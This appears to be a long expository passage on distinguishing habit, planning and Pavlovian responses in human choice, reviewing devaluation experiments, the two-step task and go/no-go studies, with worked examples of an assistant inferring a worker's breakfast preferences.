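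De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such an effect five times between 2011 and 2016. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that it was safe, so further presses for that wrist were pointless. The other experiments used a loud noise in place of the shock, a game in which some rewards lost their value, and, in two cases, Tricomi's own task. Longer training did not strengthen habits in any of the five experiments. Thirty-three trials is not much practice, but that does not explain the two failed replications. The team also aimed for at least 24 people per group, more than Tricomi had.

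Two later teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no difference between short and long training, but they drew a different conclusion, as *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Pool and colleagues ran the experiment at several sites. Gera and colleagues ran it in a scanner, as Tricomi had, in case the stress of being scanned encourages habits. Both teams sorted participants by how much they had changed their behavior and found that most people in both training groups had barely changed it. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits so effectively that one day of training is enough, so more training can add little.

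Vázquez-Millán and colleagues find this hard to believe. Habits are useful in stable situations, and a brain that formed them within an hour would often keep repeating actions that had stopped working. Even if one day were enough to start a habit, three days should make it stronger, and a good test should detect the difference.

They suspected that many of the supposedly habitual participants still wanted the food. Participants could take home what they earned instead of eating it during the test. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they felt watched or wanted to finish sooner. Others may have pressed out of boredom or because they thought the experimenters wanted a higher total. Similarly, in another experiment, smokers who had smoked as much as they wanted went on working for cigarettes, knowing that they would want them later.

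### What happened when the reward became a loss

To make the loss of worth more obvious, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Their participants saw one of two abstract images and pressed a key at their own pace. Each second, a reward had a one-in-ten chance of becoming available. One image led to gold bars and the other to diamonds, and both added equally to a final payment of up to €15. One group trained for two blocks in one day, the other for 12 blocks over three days. Of the 123 students who finished, 16 had not learned which image went with which reward. That left 107, with 55 in the short training group and 52 in the long one.

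A message then announced a crisis in which one of the rewards, such as gold, would now reduce the participant's money. Participants rated the pleasantness of each reward from −5 to 5, then resumed the task without receiving any rewards. To calculate each person's score, the researchers took the change in her pressing rate for the reward that had kept its value and subtracted the change for the one that had become a loss. If her rate stayed the same for diamonds but fell by one press per second for gold, her score would be 0 − (−1), or 1. A score near zero means that she treated both rewards alike, as someone acting out of habit would.

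Both groups pressed far less for the reward that now cost them money, and the length of training made no significant difference to how much they cut back. This is only weak evidence that training length has no effect, because a Bayesian comparison favored the model without a training effect by just 1.6 to one. But the individual results also count against the idea that one day of training creates habits in most people. The best statistical grouping put 71 participants in a cluster that adjusted strongly and 36 in one that adjusted less. Most of the 36 still cut back somewhat. A few of them never pressed for the losing reward in the test, but were placed in this cluster because they had pressed so little during training that their scores could hardly change.

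The team had wrongly predicted a single cluster of goal-directed people. However, the group with less training had more weak adjusters (24 of 55) than the group with more training (12 of 52), which is the opposite of what habit should produce. The researchers suggest that people who had practiced longer understood the task better and found the announcement less confusing.

The ratings support this explanation. People who rated the two rewards more similarly tended to change their behavior less, with a rank correlation of 0.32. They gave these ratings before the test, so they were not justifying what they had done in it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed the data from the two replications with snacks. There too, people whose liking for the devalued snack had dropped less relative to the other snack tended to change their behavior less, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and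 0.28 in Gera's. The drop in people's reported hunger after eating did not predict how much they changed their behavior.

These correlations are modest. A value of 0.32 means that the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in how people ranked, and the team had not planned this analysis in advance. The study also had no group that went through the original procedure with food, so the switch to money may have changed more than how well devaluation worked. A plain warning about losing money might prompt people to plan, though the researchers answer that some experiments that do detect the effects of training also announce the change in words. The results undermine the claim that people who kept pressing in the earlier experiments must have been acting from habit. Participants could still have formed habits and overridden them, because the test had no time pressure.

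### Persistence without habit

An assistant faces the same difficulty when the worker takes a pastry on Monday. The probability that she takes one is 97% if her taste has changed but cached values control her choice, and 98% if she still likes pastries as much as ever, so her choice hardly helps the assistant tell which is true.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she no longer wants pastries, perhaps because it overheard her complain about one. Suppose it also thinks that, if she no longer wants them, there is a 10% chance that habit controls her choice and a 90% chance that planning does. After seeing her take the pastry, it should put the probability that she took it out of habit, despite no longer wanting pastries, at about 47%, and the probability that she still wants them at about 52%. The leading explanation is now that she still wants pastries, although the assistant initially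 thought this unlikely, because the habit explanation requires both a change of taste and a habit that persists despite it.

People may also persist because they haven't noticed that the action no longer helps. Molinero and colleagues ran three experiments, the largest with 147 students. Over three days, those students practiced with one image for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. By the end of training, they pressed in about 91% of the available seconds for both images. When pressing became counterproductive, the figure fell to 40% for the heavily practiced image and 38% for the other. Extra practice had no reliable effect in any of the three experiments. In all three, people who kept pressing were more likely to believe that pressing still produced coins. Those who held this mistaken belief were still pursuing the coins, and an assistant that took their pressing for habit would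 misread what they wanted.

Persistence is sometimes the best choice. Molinero and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder responded more than others did after the link between action and reward had weakened. The difference appeared mainly when responding still improved the chance of a reward a little. If pressing has no downside, a planner should keep pressing as long as ΔP is above zero. Similarly, someone in the cafeteria should still choose a pastry that is worse than it used to be if it is better than the fruit.

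### Answering before planning finishes

If people form habits but planning overrides them, a test for habit has to make them respond before planning finishes. Hardwick and colleagues did this in 2019 with a forced-response task. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the last one. The picture that indicated which key to press appeared at varying times before that tone, so the experimenters could control how long people had to prepare.

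*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarizes an experiment in which participants learned which of four keys went with each of four pictures. They practiced either for 4,000 trials over four days or only until they knew the pairings, about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the amount of practice made no difference. With less time, people who had practiced for four days pressed the old key more often. Molinero and colleagues put the window for these errors at 300 to 600 milliseconds. The usual explanation is that the picture quickly triggers the practiced response, and that planning replaces it if there is time.

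However, pressing an old key differs from pursuing an outcome that has lost its worth. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two after identical training. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants guided a character called Sam, who contacted organizations by phone or bicycle to meet people or get out into nature. Then 29 participants learned that Sam had grown bored with one of these outcomes, so they should stop responding to the organizations that led to it. Another 28 learned that the contact method for two of the organizations had switched. In both tests, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

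With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond, participants whose task involved the switch were right on 89% of trials with the unchanged organizations, but on only 64% with the changed ones. With 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the old response was already 19 percentage points less common. Rafei and colleagues calculated a habit index for each task. They took the rate of the trained response where it was still right, subtracted its rate where it was now wrong, and subtracted the result from one. An index of zero means perfect control, and one means the change made no difference to behavior. The averages below come from the team's fitted models.

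| Time to prepare | Habit index when the correct response changed | Habit index when the outcome lost its worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The index drops steeply when the correct response has changed, as one would expect if planning catches up with a fast habit, but it barely changes when the outcome has lost its worth. People with very little time often fail to respond at all, which can look like self-control when the correct choice is to hold back. Memory may also have affected the results. Participants' knowledge of which organization led to which outcome fell from 93% on the first day to 79% on the test day. Those who remembered less tended to make more of the supposedly habitual responses, though the link was significant only after excluding two people who appeared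 to be doing the opposite of what they were told. The experiment had no group with less training, so it cannot show how much practice contributed to either kind of error.

The critical time also depends on the task. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that people with more practice tended toward their old behavior when they responded after about 0.5 to 1 second, and that this effect had mostly disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. An assistant therefore cannot use the same cutoff for every task, such as treating all choices made within 600 milliseconds as habits.

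A fast response also doesn't have to conflict with what the person wants. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target on a screen. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which most participants learned without realizing it. Occasionally participants could choose between two targets, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they chose the better one on 84.7% of these trials. Compared with blocks without a sequence, they chose it more often when it was also the next step in the sequence, and less often when the sequence led to the worse one. For half of the participants, there was substantial evidence that the sequence influenced choices differently when it conflicted with their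 goal, which suggests that people can use a habit when it helps and restrain it when it doesn't.

Researchers can avoid having to create a habit in a few days by testing one that people already have. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, used the lifelong association of green with going and red with stopping. Participants had 400 milliseconds to press a key for one color and had to hold back for the other. They were more accurate at holding back when red meant stop than when green did, but with blue and purple it made no difference which color meant stop. Telling people how well they were doing did not remove the red-green difference, but combining that feedback with a cash incentive did, so even a very old habit can be overcome when the outcome matters enough.

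Nebe and colleagues found that their six laboratory measures of habit had little in common, and that none of them correlated with people's own reports of their everyday habits. To estimate the probability that the worker's breakfast is habitual, an assistant should therefore use evidence about the breakfast itself rather than her score on a laboratory test.

### Tests that fit into daily life

A 600-millisecond deadline would be impractical in a cafeteria, but an assistant that handles orders on a phone could record how long the worker takes to choose, and compare rushed mornings with unhurried ones. If she takes the pastry only when she is in a hurry, that suggests habit, though she may also want something different on busy days. The assistant could also swap the pastry and fruit buttons and see whether she taps the old position, which would be close to Hardwick's test. If she did, it would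 show that she had learned where to tap, but little about whether she wants a pastry, since someone who loves pastries would make the same mistake.

Contingencies sometimes change on their own. If a colleague starts bringing in pastries for everyone and the worker still buys her own, that is some evidence of habit, provided she knows about the free ones and doesn't want two. The assistant would have to check what she knows before drawing any conclusion.

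Devaluation is the most informative of these tests because it directly changes what the outcome is worth. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) made it work outside the laboratory in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. They gave people a phone game that they could open whenever they liked to dig for gold, which the experimenters exchanged for real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and on average every third visit produced 15. One group learned from a message on the third day, and two others on the tenth, that their warehouses were full until the next day, so further digging could only lose money.

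Visits fell by about 88% from the day before in the group with short training, and by 77% and 72% in the groups with long training, according to the team's fitted model. Laboratory studies had failed to find this smaller drop after long training. The result is not entirely secure, because the team's preregistered statistical model did not suit the data and they had to choose another, and because the index they had designed for scoring individuals showed no difference between short and long training.

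The game also tested whether players still wanted gold, using an action they had not practiced hundreds of times. An assistant could copy this check. Right after the message, players entered a cave where they had five seconds to pick up piles of gold, each worth 15 units, at a cost of 10 per press. If their warehouse was full, they would bear the cost without being able to keep the gold. They collected less on those days than on days when they could keep it, and the size of the drop did not depend on how long they had trained.

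The assistant can test the worker without making the pastries less appealing itself. It can wait until something outside the cafeteria seems to have put her off them, note what she takes the next morning, and then offer her the same two foods in an unfamiliar way. For example, it might ask her in the afternoon to pick a snack for a meeting from a written list, without rushing her. If she took the pastry at the counter but picks fruit from the list, the probability that habit produced the morning's choice rises from 47% to about 96%. If she picks the pastry again, she very probably still likes pastries. Both conclusions assume that she chooses from the list by planning and that she wants the same thing from an afternoon snack as from breakfast.

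## Separating planning from cached values in records of choice

Outcome devaluation works only if the observer knows when an outcome lost its value. An assistant usually has only a log of a person's ordinary choices and their outcomes, and must infer from it how she makes decisions. The two-step task is psychology's main attempt at this kind of inference.

The worker's breakfast log can't separate planning from cached values, because taking a pastry always leads to a pastry. When she enjoys one, both favor taking another. They favor different choices when an action has an unusual result. Suppose she orders pastries by phone from one of two bakeries, and one day bakery A runs out and sends her a pastry from bakery B, which she loves. If she plans, she will order from B next time, but if she relies on cached values, she will order from A again, because that is what she did before the reward.

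### One trial of the two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, built an experiment on this idea. On each trial, a participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Her choice takes her to one of two second-stage states, where she chooses between two more symbols and wins either money or nothing. A leads to one state 70% of the time and to the other 30%, and B does the reverse. The chance of winning with each second-stage symbol drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so she has to keep learning.

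Suppose that every symbol starts with a value of 0.5. The participant chooses A, lands by the rare route in the state that B usually leads to, and wins there. With a learning rate of 0.2, the winning symbol's value rises to 0.6, and so does the value of the state, since she can choose that symbol whenever she gets there. A planner now calculates:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

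She switches to B. A learner who credits the win directly to her action raises A's cached value to 0.6 and leaves B's at 0.5, so she stays with A.

Someone who relies on cached values repeats her first choice more often after a win than after a loss, whichever route she took. Someone who plans is more likely to repeat it after a win by the common route and less likely to after a win by the rare route. In a statistical analysis of many trials, an overall effect of reward is therefore evidence of cached values, and an interaction between reward and route is evidence of planning.

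### The weight on planning

To estimate how much each strategy contributes, researchers fit a mixture of the two. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, write the value of a first-stage action as

Q(A) = w × Q_planner(A) + (1 − w) × Q_cached(A)

and put the result into the Boltzmann rule. The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for someone who uses only cached values.

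Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both patterns. Fourteen showed the effect of reward and ten showed the interaction; seven showed both. The median weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the group fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Participants also tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward.

At a weight of 0.39, A has a value of 0.57 and B 0.53 after the worked trial, so a typical participant would lean toward staying. She would favor B only if her weight were above 0.71. At the group's median β of 5.2, and ignoring the general tendency to repeat, a pure planner would stay with A on 45% of such trials and a pure cached-value learner on 63%. Seeing her stay once is therefore weak evidence, favoring cached values by only 1.4 to one. An assistant would need a long record with many mix-ups between bakeries to estimate the worker's weight at all.

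### Planners with a mistaken model of the task

The analysis assumes that a planner knows how the task works. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt that assumption while trying to study habits. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a blog post about their 2020 paper, they recall that their participants' choices fitted neither strategy, which led them to conclude that people had misunderstood the task. When they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that explained why rare transitions happen, the signs of cached values disappeared.

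The numbers come from an earlier conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018). One group heard a story about magic carpets and the other a story about spaceships, with 21 people in one group and 24 in the other. The odds were the same as in the original task. The poster compares the two groups' fitted weights with those from the original study and from a version that Kool and colleagues ran online with 206 people.

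| Version of the task | Lower quartile | Median weight on planning | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Online version | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Magic carpet story | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Even the story groups had weights below 1, but mistaken planning could explain the shortfall. In the spaceship version, a win influenced the next choice about equally whether the first-stage pictures stayed the same or changed to different ones with the same meaning. A cached value belongs to a particular option in a particular situation, so it should not carry over to different pictures.

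Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated people who always planned but had a mistaken model of the task. Some believed that one first-stage symbol was unlucky, so they halved the value of whatever followed it. Others learned faster after common transitions than after rare ones, with learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2, as people might if they dismissed unusual events as flukes. The standard analysis classified both groups as using a mixture of planning and cached values.

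The worked trial shows how this can happen. A planner with a learning rate of 0.2 favors B by 0.04 after a win by the rare route and A by 0.04 after a win by the common route, so the effect of winning cancels out across the two routes. The planner who dismisses flukes also favors B by 0.04 after a rare win, but she favors A by 0.16 after a common one. On average, winning makes her more likely to repeat her choice, as if she were relying on cached values. Similarly, the worker might wrongly assume that bakery A picked the replacement with care, and order from A again because she is planning to get another pastry just as good. Her order would still be sound evidence that she likes pastries.

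This does not show that all signs of cached values come from confusion. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave people a simplified version of the task and told them nothing about its structure. In the first 300 trials, 67 healthy volunteers strongly tended to repeat choices that had won, and the effect of a win did not depend significantly on the route that led to it. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 had begun to plan. Explaining the task then increased planning sharply, which supports Feher da Silva and Hare's point about instructions. But three models of mistaken planners each fit the choices from the earlier sessions worse than the usual models did. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because people could misunderstand the task in many other ways.

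The effect of the story has also been hard to reproduce. Another team used the magic carpet version with 59 students and again found a mixture of planning and cached values. Leaving out students who failed questions about the task made no meaningful difference.

### Routines and rules that mimic the two strategies

Dezfouli and Balleine, who regard habits as sequences of actions that run as a unit, offered another explanation for the effect of reward. Suppose a participant decides at the outset to press the left key twice, ignoring the state in between, and arrives at a picture of money. In her model of the task, "left, left" now leads to money, so she repeats it, whether she got there by the common or the rare route. Her first choices look as though they came from cached values, even though she planned them.

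Morris and Cushman (2019) noticed in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that this explanation works only because every win ends at the same picture. In their version, each second-stage option was worth a drifting number of points between −5 and 5, and the final screen showed which option the participant had chosen. Someone planning whole sequences could then tell which option had earned the points, and simulated planners of this kind no longer showed an overall effect of reward. The 96 human participants still showed that effect, along with the interaction that indicates planning.

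Participants also used sequences. After a win, those who repeated their first key press tended to repeat the second, even when they had landed in a different state from the one before, and they pressed it faster. But sequences cannot explain all the signs of cached values in this task. The participants had heard a story about spaceships and a full description of the transitions, so good instructions do not always remove those signs.

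The opposite error, in which choices look planned although the person made them without considering outcomes, is a greater concern for an assistant. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a learner that keeps separate cached values for A and B for each combination of the last outcome and the state in which it occurred. With practice, it acquires rules such as "after a win in B's usual state, choose B." It switches after the worked trial, as a planner would, without predicting where B leads. Another simulated learner estimated which state was currently more rewarding and had a fixed response to each answer. Its choices also looked planned.

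Small changes to the task can create the same confusion. When Akam and colleagues made the common route more reliable and the difference between good and bad options larger, a simple cached-value learner showed the interaction that is supposed to indicate planning. This happened because the learner's values before each trial were correlated with what happened during the trial. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed this error but did not identify the rule-following learners. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that modest design changes could make purely model-free learners look like planners.

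People may even do their planning in advance. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022), participants chose between colored shapes, and only the color affected which state came next. They later rated how rewarding each shape was. The ratings of 26 people depended partly on whether a win had followed a common or a rare transition, although shape did not affect the transitions. People seem to have used their knowledge of the task to decide what deserved credit and stored the result. The effect was absent when nobody had explained the task's structure. Daw and colleagues' brain scans fit this account, because activity in the striatum that researchers had attributed to model-free learning also reflected values computed by planning.

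On the day of the mix-up, the worker might therefore credit bakery B and from then on order from B without thinking. Her later orders would look planned in the log, but the planning happened before she placed them. If she later stopped liking pastries, her stored preference for B would be as out of date as any other cached value.

### When planning is not worth the effort

A low weight on planning may also be a sensible response to the task. Kool and colleagues simulated people with different weights, learning rates and amounts of noise in their choices, and the weight had almost no effect on how much they won. In Akam and colleagues' simulations of the original task, a cached-value learner won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than a simulated learner that picked the first symbol at random and learned only at the second stage. In their version with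 clearer differences between options, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the cached-value learner on 59.4%.

Kool and colleagues designed another version in which planning earns more reward, and people planned more in it. Participants see one of two pairs of rockets, and each rocket always leads to the same state. If a rocket from one pair leads to a large reward, a planner will also choose the rocket from the other pair that leads to the same state. A cached-value learner has to learn about each pair separately. An assistant reading a log is more likely to find this kind of evidence than a bakery mix-up. For example, the worker might order a pastry by phone, enjoy it, and then choose the same bakery the first time she uses a delivery app.

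People who don't plan may still know the structure of the task. In the first session of Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' study, when choices showed no significant sign of planning, participants pressed the second key after about 399 milliseconds on common transitions and 514 on rare ones. They had learned what usually came next but were not using that knowledge to choose. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found similar evidence in people's mouse movements. So a person with a low planning weight may still be able to plan when enough is at stake.

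The weight may also change from one situation to another. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found in *When models matter* that people came to rely more or less on planning depending on what their environment had rewarded. Lei and Solway (2022) analyzed four datasets in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* and found that the influence of planning fell as the planner's values and the cached values moved further apart. They had expected planning to gain influence when the two favored different actions. If the same happened at breakfast, a weight estimated while the worker still liked pastries would overstate how much planning guided her after her taste changed. However, Lei and Solway could not rule out another explanation, because disagreement between the systems was correlated with larger differences between the options within each system.

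Recent work is moving away from a constant weight. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a model of two-step choices in which the weight varies from trial to trial and other terms track recent surprises and missed responses. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the standard mixture as a baseline and uses language models to search for a better model. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, report that networks with only one to four units often outperform classical models of decision-making. An assistant that fits the standard mixture may precisely estimate a quantity that does not describe the person well.

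### What a fitted weight says about habit

Researchers still use the task to study habit, as in *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (2025), even though nothing in it loses its worth. Daw and colleagues see the drifting rewards as a continual version of the devaluation test, because a planner must keep adjusting her first choice as the second-stage states become better or worse. But the drift only changes where the money is likely to be. Participants want money throughout, so someone who relies on cached values still chooses in a way that reflects what she wants now.

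The signs of cached values also don't grow with practice, although signs of habit should. Daw and colleagues found no significant trend toward habit over the session. Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, trained 20 people over five sessions, and the balance stayed much the same. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found the effect of reward from the start of the first session, before anyone could have formed a habit.

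The most direct evidence comes from *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, which combined a two-step task with outcome devaluation in two experiments. People who showed more planning while learning were more likely to stop choosing an outcome once it lost its value. The strength of the model-free pattern, which reflects reliance on cached values, had no detectable relationship of its own with whether people kept choosing the devalued outcome.

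A single weight hides that difference because it is a ratio. In the Boltzmann rule, planning has strength βw and cached values have strength β(1 − w), and Lei and Solway estimate the two separately. If two people both have a planning strength of 2 but cached-value strengths of 1 and 6, their weights are 0.67 and 0.25. Yet the devaluation experiments give no clear reason to expect the second person to persist longer. An assistant should therefore estimate the two strengths separately and focus more on the one for planning.

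If habits store repetitions instead of rewards, as Collins's results suggest, they may not affect the weight. The usual analysis would assign them to a separate term for the general tendency to repeat choices. Daw and colleagues found this tendency in their participants but did not count it as either strategy.

Weights also provide little information about people with serious problems of self-control. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, the average weight was 0.63 and did not differ significantly between mild, moderate and severe cases. Sometimes the task fails to detect planning in anyone. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports no evidence of planning on the task in patients with brain damage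 or in the comparison groups, although a strategy game revealed differences in how far ahead they looked.

These differences between studies would matter a great deal if an assistant used a weight from one of them to predict the worker's breakfast. On the Monday after she goes off pastries, the pastry has a planned value of 0 but still has a cached value of 0.95, and the fruit has a value of 0.6 under both. With β at 10, the mixture predicts that she will take the pastry 72% of the time with the median weight from the online version, a little under half the time with the original study's median, and about 2% of the time with the median from the magic carpet story. All three versions used the same odds, so the prediction depends on which other people the weight came from and what the experimenters had told them.

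## Recognizing approach and avoidance that ignore consequences

The two-step task divides choices among planning, cached values and a tendency to repeat, but none of these covers the worker's attraction to the smell of baking, which is a Pavlovian response. A habit starts as an action a person chooses and then practices, whereas the action in a Pavlovian response is built in and learning supplies only the prediction that triggers it.

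### Actions that nobody taught

Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds had never approached food or water. When a small key lit up before each delivery of food or water, the chicks went to it and made the feeding or drinking movements typical of their species. They did not do this for a key paired with sand, and they rarely responded when the light had no connection with food or water. The chicks had learned what the light predicted, but they could not have learned the movements from experience.

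The experimenters put these chicks on an omission schedule, in which a response cancels the reward. Dayan and colleagues describe the best-known version, from 1969, in which pigeons got food after a key lit up unless they pecked it. The pigeons pecked less than they would have without this rule, but they kept pecking and so lost food.

Habit does not explain this well. Pecking never earned food, so its cached value should have stayed at zero while the value of holding back rose. Repetition might keep a bird pecking once it had begun, but then the chicks whose light predicted nothing should have pecked too.

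In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) changed the effect of walking instead. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight alley with a food cup that moved whenever they did. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that walked ten centimeters toward the cup ended up ten centimeters farther from it, so it could reach the food only by walking away. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so walking toward the cup still worked but took longer.

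Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. With the slower cup, chicks reached the food on 99% of trials when only the cup moved and on 94% when everything they could see moved with it. With the faster cup, the figures were 35% and 22%. Many of these chicks repeatedly chased the cup away, some so fast that they slipped and fell. One got around the problem by sidestepping along the alley, facing the wall, until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was straight in front of him, and only then lowering his head to eat. He succeeded on 54 of his last 60 trials, but if he lowered his head at the wrong moment, he chased the cup like the others.

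Dayan and colleagues attribute this failure to Pavlovian approach, but Hershberger did not call it Pavlovian. He argued that a chick selects what to approach and its legs then automatically close the gap it sees, which backfires when walking forward widens the gap. On either reading, the chick can choose a target but not the movements for reaching it. The planner-only model treats every step as planned, so an observer who used it and knew how the cup moved would wrongly conclude that the chicks preferred to keep their food at a distance.

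### The same goals with fewer actions

People who give in to temptation seem to want two things at once, and some economists explain this with an emotional system that has short-term goals and a deliberate one that also has long-term goals. Dayan and colleagues propose that the Pavlovian system may have the same goals as the other systems but only a few ways of pursuing them, mostly approach and withdrawal. They point out that animals will learn to press a lever to switch on a light that previously signaled food, so the system that learns actions also values the light. That system leads the animal to press the lever, while the Pavlovian system leads it to approach the light.

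Their model of the pigeon shows how this can go wrong. Let q be the cached value of each action, v the average reward the bird expects when the key lights up, and ω the weight on the Pavlovian response, between 0 and 1. The strength of the case for holding back is

D = (1 − ω) × (q(hold back) − q(peck)) − ω × v

and the probability of holding back is 1 / (1 + exp(−μD)), where μ does the same job as β in the Boltzmann rule. Holding back always earns food and pecking never does, so after enough learning the two cached values are 1 and 0. With μ at 5, a bird with no Pavlovian weight would hold back on 99% of trials. With a weight of 0.2 it does so on about 95%, and with a weight of 0.8 on fewer than 40%. The expected reward counts only in favor of pecking, so the more often the bird succeeds in holding back, the more food it expects and the stronger the urge to peck becomes.

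Dayan and colleagues do not attribute all impatience to such responses, because people also discount the future unevenly in purely intellectual tasks, where there is nothing to approach. But nearness in time does seem to prompt action. In *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* (2025), people pressed a key more often when a reward would come immediately than when it would come later, even on trials where pressing was wrong, though a considerable number of participants showed no such effect or the opposite one. Someone who grabs an immediate reward may therefore care more about the future than her choice suggests.

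### Pressing when doing nothing would pay

To measure this bias in people, an experimenter has to vary the correct action separately from what is at stake. *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012) did so with 47 adults. On each trial, participants saw one of four abstract images and then a circle on one side of the screen. They could press a key to show which side it was on, or do nothing. The four images covered every combination of correct response (pressing or doing nothing) and stake (winning £1 or avoiding a £1 loss). A correct response brought the better result 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants saw each image 60 times and had to learn the correct response by trial and error.

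They were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at doing nothing to avoid a loss than to win. The size of the effect is clearest in a follow-up with 90 volunteers, *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013). Some volunteers took a placebo, some levodopa, which raises dopamine, and others a drug that acts on serotonin. The table gives the share of correct responses.

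| Correct response | All groups | Placebo | Levodopa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 93.6% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| Press to avoid losing | 81.9% | 77.6% | 83.7% |
| Do nothing to win | 53.9% | 53.6% | 64.8% |
| Do nothing to avoid losing | 79.4% | 85.6% | 77.3% |

When winning required participants to do nothing, they performed little better than chance. Levodopa weakened the bias, although the researchers had thought it might strengthen it because of dopamine's role in the energetic pursuit of reward.

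In both studies, the best model of the choices added a Pavlovian term to ordinary learning:

W(press) = Q(press) + b + π × V(s)

W(do nothing) = Q(do nothing)

Q is the cached value of each response, and b is a constant tendency to press. V(s) is the average result the person expects after seeing image s, whatever she does, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian influence. The Boltzmann rule then uses the weights W instead of values, and the model allows for random lapses.

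Suppose a person has learned exactly what each response is worth when doing nothing is the way to win, so Q is 0.8 for doing nothing and 0.2 for pressing. Let b be 0.2, π be 1 and β be 5, and ignore lapses. Without the Pavlovian term, pressing would have a weight of 0.4 and she would press on 12% of trials. But if she has been right half the time so far, V is 0.5, which raises the weight of pressing to 0.9, and she presses on 62% of trials. Doing better raises V, which makes her press more and so do worse, and her pressing settles at about 57% of trials. If the outcomes are losses instead of wins, doing nothing is still better by 0.6, but V is −0.5 if she has been right half the time, and she presses on only 1% of trials.

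An assistant that trusted the planner-only model would conclude from the 57% that pressing was worth 0.06 more to her than doing nothing, when it is worth 0.6 less. Her presses show that she expects something good when she sees the image, but not that she prefers pressing. The same caution applies to avoidance. Guitart-Masip and colleagues mention the pedestrian who freezes in front of an oncoming car, and nobody would infer that the pedestrian wanted to be hit. Avoidance can also be harder to recognize than approach, because a threat may make an animal withdraw, freeze or attack. Dayan and colleagues cite a report that squirrel monkeys punished for biting a leash tended to bite it more.

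### Whether the bias distorts what people learn

The formula leaves the cached values intact, so an assistant that could subtract the Pavlovian term would recover what the person had learned about each response. Subtracting it would not work if people learned more from a reward when they had acted to get it. Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, compared these explanations in 56 adults, half of whom waited half a second for the result and half 6.5 seconds. The bias appeared at both delays, and the formula fitted better than models with biased learning. But the advantage was small for the average participant, and the best-fitting model differed between participants.

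Other recent evidence suggests that acting may add to the value people see in something. In *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (2026), participants chose between pairs of cues after learning. They preferred cues that had required a press to those that had required holding back, more strongly than the difference in past results could explain.

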